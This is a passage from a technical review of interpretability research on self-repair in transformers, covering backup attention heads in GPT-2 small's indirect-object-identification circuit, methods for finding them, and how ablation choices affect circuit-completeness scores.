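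The test is somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and copy it, and separated the three strongest contributors from the weak ones. The three strongest were the known name movers. The five weak ones were three documented backups and two heads, 11.1 and 11.6, that are not in the 26-head circuit. CoAx scored 0.983 at ranking these five, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. This suggests that the documented circuit lacks some backups, although the supporting measurements are mostly averages over all five heads.

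The main result held under other changes. ROC-AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 with zero, mean, resampling and random Gaussian replacement values, and 0.92 or 0.93 on two other sentence templates. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but the method still scored 0.909 with candidates limited to those layers. Holding the model's normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983.

### Supplying the right primary set

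The researchers also checked whether removing any three heads would have exposed the same backups. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the logit difference, size of the output change as measured by E, and depth. ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance, when they used these sets as S. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers specifically rather than to general damage.

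The method therefore also depends on the analyst's choice of S. Using the S-inhibition heads as S gave a score of 0.69, and using the induction heads gave 0.36. Adding unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score gradually, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. Leaving out some name movers did not lower the score, and a single one was enough to reach 0.94.

For IOI, an analyst who knew of one name mover could have found much of the backup branch. In a new circuit, the analyst has no documented backups against which to check the choice of S. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem that their method does not solve.

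### Freezing a component to test whether it carries the repair

Growth in a head's effect shows that the model has come to depend on the head, but not that a change in the head's output makes up for the loss. To test this, the researchers ablate S, then fix the candidate's output at its value in the intact model. The candidate still writes to the residual stream but can no longer respond to the removal:

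repair(u | S) = performance without S − performance without S and with u frozen

Freezing can distinguish active redundancy from a dormant backup, which ablation can't do. In the earlier example of two heads whose total is capped at 2, an actively redundant B always writes 2, while a dormant B writes 2 only after A is removed.

| Intervention | Active redundancy | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| A ablated | 2 | 2 |
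| A ablated, B also ablated | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated, B frozen | 2 | 0 |

An active duplicate doesn't need to change its output, so freezing it costs nothing. A dormant backup frozen at 0 can't take over.

When Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads in the CoAx ranking, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads therefore contribute some of the repair, but a large drop does not show that they are the backups. Freezing the heads that best followed the name movers' activity lowered the logit difference by 1.97, and freezing the top eight from AtP* GradDrop, none of which was a documented backup, lowered it by 1.36. Freezing a suppressor at full strength would also lower it, because the suppressor could no longer weaken.

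The backups respond gradually. As the researchers reduced the name movers' output to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.104. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that such heads respond in proportion to the lost signal rather than switching on at a threshold.

### Other mechanisms and other models

Only IOI in GPT-2 small has documented backups, so the researchers used freezing as the standard for other mechanisms. They tested four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three prompt templates each. For each of the 12 combinations, they ranked all candidates by CoAx score on one set of prompts and by measured repair on a second set.

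The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order.

| Primary set | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token | 0.030 |

The 12 cases are not independent, because the three for each primary set share the same heads. When the researchers accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval for the average was 0.047 to 0.201. Even for the name movers, where the method ranks known backups well, the score poorly predicts how much a given head contributes to the repair. This may be partly because most heads contribute almost nothing, which makes their order largely noise.

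The next experiment used eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and S was the model's four strongest induction heads. Each method selected ten more heads to remove. The table gives the total loss of performance after both removals, divided by the average loss when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP* GradDrop |
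|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |

CoAx outperformed random selection on all eight models, but single ablation, which needs only the intact model, did more damage on three of them. AtP* GradDrop also did more damage than CoAx on three models, and its average over the six model families was slightly higher (6.86 against 6.70).

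Damage is only indirect evidence of a backup, because removing any heads that matter for the task causes it. On IOI, removing the name movers and the documented backups left accuracy at 71%. Removing the name movers and the top eight heads from AtP* GradDrop lowered it to 18%, although none of those eight was a documented backup. The results on the eight models therefore show that the method finds heads that matter, but not that those heads are backups.

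### Adding the selected heads to the circuit

Finally, Gong and colleagues added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit that lacked the backups and measured its incompleteness. Their measure compares how much the circuit and the model respond to losing S:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|

Unlike Wang and colleagues' 2022 score, D excludes any gap between circuit and model that existed before the removal, so a low D doesn't mean that the circuit performs like the model. D also covers only the removal of S, whereas the 2022 score has to be small for every K. The values below therefore aren't comparable with the gap of 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found by greedy search.

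As another check, the researchers removed the name movers together with each selected set of eight heads, and compared the resulting logit differences with those after removing the name movers and the documented backups. A small distance between the two results means the selected heads play a similar role to the documented backups.

| Heads added to the circuit | D(C) | Documented backups among them | Distance from the documented removal |
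|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – | – |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| Most similar in activity to the name movers | 0.40 | 3 | 1.79 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0.31 | 0 | 2.70 |
| CoAx | 0.24 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Largest effect after S is removed | 0.18 | 1 | 1.71 |

Adding the CoAx heads roughly halved the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. The CoAx set did better on this measure than the documented circuit, which scored 0.30, even though only half of its heads are documented backups. It also came closest to the documented removal of any set in the table, but its distance of 0.99 is still large compared with the 1.30 by which the documented removal lowers the logit difference. Random heads were only 0.25 further away.

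The eight heads with the largest effect after S is removed gave the lowest incompleteness, 0.18, but only one of them is a documented backup. Freezing them caused a drop of only 0.03, so they do almost none of the repair. Removing them disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the CoAx set.

A set of unsuitable heads can get a low score because D combines all the responses into one number. In the model of A and B, removing A costs the circuit {A} 3 and the model 0.5, so D is 2.5. Suppose the model also has heads G and H, and that after A is removed, G adds 2 and H subtracts 2. Adding G to the circuit reduces its loss from 3 to 1 and lowers D to 0.5, even though H cancels G in the model and the circuit still lacks B.

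A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that the analyst has found the right components. An analyst who chose between these sets by that score alone would have added seven heads that are not known backups and left out seven known backups.

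## Whether a failed test shows a backup or an effect of the ablation

A high incompleteness score can also mislead. If the model keeps much of its performance after losing K while the circuit fails, an analyst will usually conclude that the circuit lacks a backup. But researchers have proposed at least four explanations for what happens inside the model:

- A dormant component switches on and does the task (recruitment).
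- A component that opposed the answer in the intact model weakens, because it no longer receives the signal it was opposing (release).
- The normalisation step before the output divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left (rescaling).
- The ablation gives later components inputs that real text never produces, and their response says little about how the model normally works.

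A failed test can reflect both a backup and an effect of the ablation. For example, a backup may activate only when another head outputs exactly 0, which may never happen without the ablation.

### Recruitment and release in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues use a simple equation to distinguish recruitment from release. A component outputs x, which equals the input u in the intact model. A later component adds f(x, u), so the final output is y = x + f(x, u). The table uses u = 3.

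| Type of response | f(x, u) | y in the intact model | y with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Release | −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both rows, so an analyst who measures only the change can't tell them apart.

The incompleteness score can distinguish recruitment from release. If the proposed circuit contains only x, the analyst can remove x from both the circuit and the model. Under recruitment, the model still scores 3 and the circuit scores 0, so the incompleteness score is 3. Under release, both score 0, so the incompleteness score is 0. In that case, the omission was already visible as a faithfulness gap before the removal, when the circuit scored 3 and the model scored 0.

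Release therefore doesn't produce a high score on its own after x is removed, because something outside the circuit must still promote the answer. If another omitted head always adds 2, then without x the model scores 2 and the circuit scores 0. The model's score then comes from a head that was active all along, and the release only stops the opposing component from cancelling it.

### Evidence from before 2025

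The early evidence supports both recruitment and release. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating an important attention layer made a later attention layer promote the answer more strongly, which they named the Hydra effect. MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

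Attention and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. Attention's share was larger when the ablated layer was early in the network. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that no longer lowered the answer's logit.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains how release works in one head of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, head 10.7, a negative name mover, attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text.

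In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so ablating them leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress. Copy suppression accounts for nearly all of the negative heads' 39% share of self-repair, but the backup heads use a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text instead of a single task. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it directly helped the correct answer most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

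Some of the recovery came from individual MLP neurons that opposed the answer less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of a layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

### Rescaling by the normalisation step

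Rushing and Nanda also found recovery that didn't depend on any head or neuron changing its output. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream becomes larger. If nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

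Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where logit is the original value and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although the output of every other component is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. They treat this as evidence that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement. The effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation's scaling factor fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head, in the last attention layer, sometimes raised the correct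 logit even though the head had been helping and only normalisation could respond to its removal.

Rescaling can exaggerate an incompleteness score but can't create one. It multiplies logit differences by a positive number, so it leaves a difference of 0 at 0 and can't change which name has the higher logit. Rescaling also explains little of what the search for IOI backups found, since Gong and colleagues recovered the backups more accurately when they held normalisation fixed.

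### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues (October 2026) argue that self-repair is mainly release. In their account, later components already respond to the signal in a fixed way, and the ablation only changes what they receive.

The researchers tested this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the claimed fact. The researchers measured the average logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect.

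Instead of only deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on the counterpart. The midpoint and contrast are

m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

At a dose of +1, the core has its normal activation. At −1, it has the activation from the counterpart, which fully reverses the signal. At 0, it has the midpoint of these two activations, which favours neither answer.

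#### A worked case

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is then 2, and the contrast is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

| Intervention | Activation and dose, true statement | Activation and dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, dose +1 | 1, dose +1 |
| Set both to the midpoint | 2, dose 0 | 2, dose 0 |
| Swap the two activations | 1, dose −1 | 3, dose −1 |
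| Zero ablation | 0, dose −2 | 0, dose +2 |

Zero ablation goes past full reversal on the true statement and doubles the original signal on the false one. Because the core now outputs 0 on both, later components can no longer use it to tell the two statements apart, but neither statement is at its neutral dose.

Suppose a later neuron multiplies the core's activation by −0.4 and adds the result to the score for "true" over "false". The next table gives the neuron's contribution to the right answer, so the sign flips for the false statement.

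| Core activation | True statement | False statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (3 and 1) | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Midpoint (2 and 2) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Zero (0 and 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron multiplies its input by −0.4 throughout and never switches on. An analyst who tested only true statements would see its contribution rise by 0.4 after setting the core to the midpoint and by 1.2 after setting it to zero, so zero ablation would seem to trigger three times as much repair. Averaged over true and false statements, the rise is 0.4 with either method.

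#### The fitted line

Ahmad and colleagues describe the contribution of a later component as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

To measure E, they replace the component's output with its output on the counterpart and record how much the score for the right answer falls. The term *own* is the part of the contribution that doesn't change with the dose, and γ is the slope of the contribution against the dose. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive slope a relay.

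The neuron in the example has own = 0 and γ = −0.8. Its contribution by this measure is −0.8 in the intact model and 0 at the midpoint. At a dose of −2, the line gives +1.6, but ordinary zero ablation would not produce this value. In the researchers' procedure, the counterpart's core moves the opposite way, so the counterpart's activation is 4 when the true statement's is 0. Under zero ablation both are 0, so replacing the neuron's output with its counterpart output changes nothing. The paper's appendix notes this difference. A fixed replacement value can remove a component's opposition but can't turn it into support in this way.

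#### Results in four models

The researchers used the weights to choose which components to test, selecting those that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. Of these, 81 came after the core and could respond to it. The researchers fitted each line to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The lines also predicted responses at doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers had left out of the fit. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

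Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% because they measured something different, namely how much of a deleted head's contribution returned through normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much normalisation altered a later neuron's apparent contribution after a swap.

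The range of the fit is a serious limit because ordinary ablations often fall outside it. The response flattens beyond a dose of −1, so the line no longer predicts it there. On the factual task, mean ablation reached a dose with a magnitude of 5.1. Even within the range, a curve fitted the omitted doses better than the line, although the curvature was small. The main experiments also cover only one task, with the answer read from a single token.

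### The ten IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on IOI in GPT-2 small. They swapped the two names in each sentence to create the counterpart and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads from the known circuit and related work that come after these two, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

Only four of the seven heads that followed the line are among Wang and colleagues' eight backups. The others are the name mover 10.0, the negative name mover 10.7, and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues classify as a backup although it is not in the 26-head circuit. Of the three heads that did not follow the line, backups 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, and the negative name mover 11.10 had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7.

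Vaidyanathan and colleagues had measured some of the same heads differently, by ablating each one before and after removing all three name movers. The last column shows their results, with a positive number meaning that the head helps.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Effect before and after removal of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.25, then +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.36, then +0.24 |
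| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | +0.05, then +0.31 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Rises by 0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Changes by at most 0.02 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012, not reliable | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004, not reliable | Changes by at most 0.02 |

The two methods put the heads in the same order except for 10.6, which makes it less likely that the larger responses are artefacts of one procedure. But the sample is small and some classifications are fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurement taken on the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed, and a head that comes before the core, and so can't respond to it, did pass.

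### What a negative slope leaves open

Much of the evidence fits both the dose account and Gong and colleagues' July 2026 account, in which removing the name movers recruits dormant backups, though the two seem to conflict. A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer in the intact model, because its contribution there is own + γ. The table shows three invented components with the same slope.

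| own | γ | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution at the neutral dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three components are counterweights under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but only the one with own = 0 opposes the answer before the ablation and stops afterwards. The one with own = 0.5 is a dormant backup that becomes active in proportion to the lost signal, and the one with own = 1 already supports the answer before the ablation and supports it more afterwards.

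A straight line is therefore evidence against a sudden switch within the fitted range, but not against gradual recruitment. On the factual task, the researchers measured the components in the intact model and found that many worked against the right answer, which is separate evidence for opposition. For the IOI heads, the negative slopes alone can't establish opposition. The researchers also acknowledge that some components may barely respond to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

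Several of Gong and colleagues' results fit either account. The backups' effects grew gradually, and removing other heads did not expose the same backups. We would expect the second result from either dedicated backups or fixed connections to the name movers. Freezing a later component would also prevent recovery under both accounts.

The heads differ more than either account suggests. Head 10.2 does almost nothing in the intact model and supports the answer after the ablation, as a dormant backup should. Head 10.7 strongly opposes the answer in the intact model, and most of its change is a release from that opposition. Head 11.2 shows both effects, going from opposing the answer to supporting it. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly change in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

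The completeness test measures what an omitted component contributes after the removal. If the ablation puts the core at its neutral dose and the contributions add up, this contribution equals own. The test would detect the invented components with own = 0.5 and own = 1, but not the one with own = 0. A high score can therefore indicate a real omission even if the component never switched on.

### How the replacement value changes a circuit's score

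The dose formula also helps explain why different kinds of ablation give different results. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is 0. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference set is balanced, but it can be far from neutral on a particular prompt. Suppose the activations on a pair are 2.05 and 1.95, and the dataset average is 2.2. The midpoint is 2 and the contrast is −0.1, so the dose is 2(2 − 2.2)/(−0.1), or +4. The average is only slightly off the midpoint, but the dose is large because the contrast is small. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the fitted range on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

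When resampling draws equally from true and false statements, about half the replacements have the same answer as the prompt and leave the signal almost intact, while the other half reverse it. Averaging the results does not make any individual replacement neutral. Wang and colleagues' three-name reference sentences avoid this problem in IOI because they contain no correct answer to copy.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that circuit evaluations vary widely with the ablation method, citing *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) among other work. The two faithfulness gaps for the 26-head IOI circuit, 0.46 and 1.44, are an example, but the groups that measured them also differed in whether they kept the circuit's heads at every position in the sentence.

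The choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit seems to work, as it did for the in-context learning circuit in Qwen3-4B. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, it also determined whether removing the whole model did less damage than removing the IOI circuit.

Replacement prompts can also hide parts of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used random names, induction head 5.5 ranked second among all 144 heads. When they swapped the two names instead, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26. The swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same place, so the heads that detect the repetition have nearly the same output on both prompts. A completeness test with those replacements could miss these heads because ablating them would change little.

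### Interactions in patching results

Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this dependence on the rest of the model as an interaction. It is the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In terms of the model's performance Y, the interaction is

Y(clean) − Y(clean, component corrupted) − Y(corrupted, component restored) + Y(corrupted)

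For one sender of the earlier OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate.

Name mover 9.9 has an interaction of −2.281. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. A search that used only noising would badly underestimate one of the main heads in the circuit.

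A later component that always subtracted a fixed share of what 9.9 writes could not produce this result alone. If it subtracted 80%, noising and denoising would both show the remaining 20%. The large interaction means that the response to 9.9 depends on the rest of the prompt. Copy suppression is a likely reason. Head 10.7 suppresses a predicted name when that name appears earlier in the text. The corrupted prompt contains different names, so 10.7 has no earlier copy of the restored name to attend to. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs in which both sentences contained the same two names, so their fitted slopes would not reveal this difference.

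An interaction also doesn't show that a head is a backup. The four IOI backups that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions with the rest of the model, including the three whose effects hardly change without the name movers. A head's score combines its interactions with everything else in the model, and several mechanisms can produce the same sign.

Interactions shrink as the clean and corrupted prompts become more similar, and they disappear if the downstream computation is linear in the activations. In most of the small compiled transformers used as benchmarks, this computation is nearly linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such transformers. A method that recovers the correct circuit in these transformers may still fail in a trained language model with self-repair.

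### Whether dormant backups belong in the circuit

Even when an analyst finds a true dormant backup, it isn't obvious that the circuit should include it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the components that would compensate if that layer were ablated. In the Suzy and Billy example, an account of how the bottle broke can leave out Billy's rock, but someone who wants to protect the bottle has to stop both throws.

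An explanation of how the intact model answers a particular set of prompts can reasonably leave out a dormant backup, because the backup makes no difference to those answers. Rushing and Nanda also point out that an ablation may create internal states that no input could produce and that training did not prepare the model to respond to sensibly. McGrath and colleagues note that protecting against ablation looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is too strict for this kind of explanation, since a circuit can fail it and still correctly describe the intact computation.

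The case for including backups in a circuit is stronger when people intend to change the model. Someone who removed the three name movers to disable IOI would find the model still doing the task almost as well, but from a circuit without the backups they would have expected a large loss. Gong and colleagues therefore treat the backups as part of how the model sustains the behaviour after damage. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to know whether a mechanism is the model's only way to do a task.

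Whether a head looks like a backup also depends on the range of inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text, without any ablation. The backups also began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Heads that are dormant on 15 IOI templates may therefore be part of the normal mechanism on other inputs. An explanation of how GPT-2 small copies names in general would then have to include them, even if an explanation of those templates could omit them.

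Rushing and Nanda speculate that the iterative inference hypothesis explains this. Under this hypothesis, each layer improves on the current guess, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it also signals that the job is done, so the others stay idle. If an analyst removes that head, the job is left undone and a later head does it. A backup would then be an ordinary head that is usually idle because an earlier head has already done its job. However, they also saw little sign of self-repair for previous token and induction heads, so the hypothesis doesn't cover every kind of head.

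Researchers could test whether backups matter in an intact model by looking for ordinary prompts on which the name movers contribute little. If the backups contribute more on those prompts, the model uses them in normal operation, and the objection that ablation creates impossible internal states no longer applies to them.

The disagreement concerns only components that are nearly idle on the prompts under study, such as head 10.2, which has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model. Head 10.7 already lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, so an explanation of that model must include it whether or not it also takes part in self-repair. Active duplicates belong in the explanation for the same reason. An analyst can list the idle heads separately and name the removal that activates them, so that readers can decide whether to include them for their own purposes.
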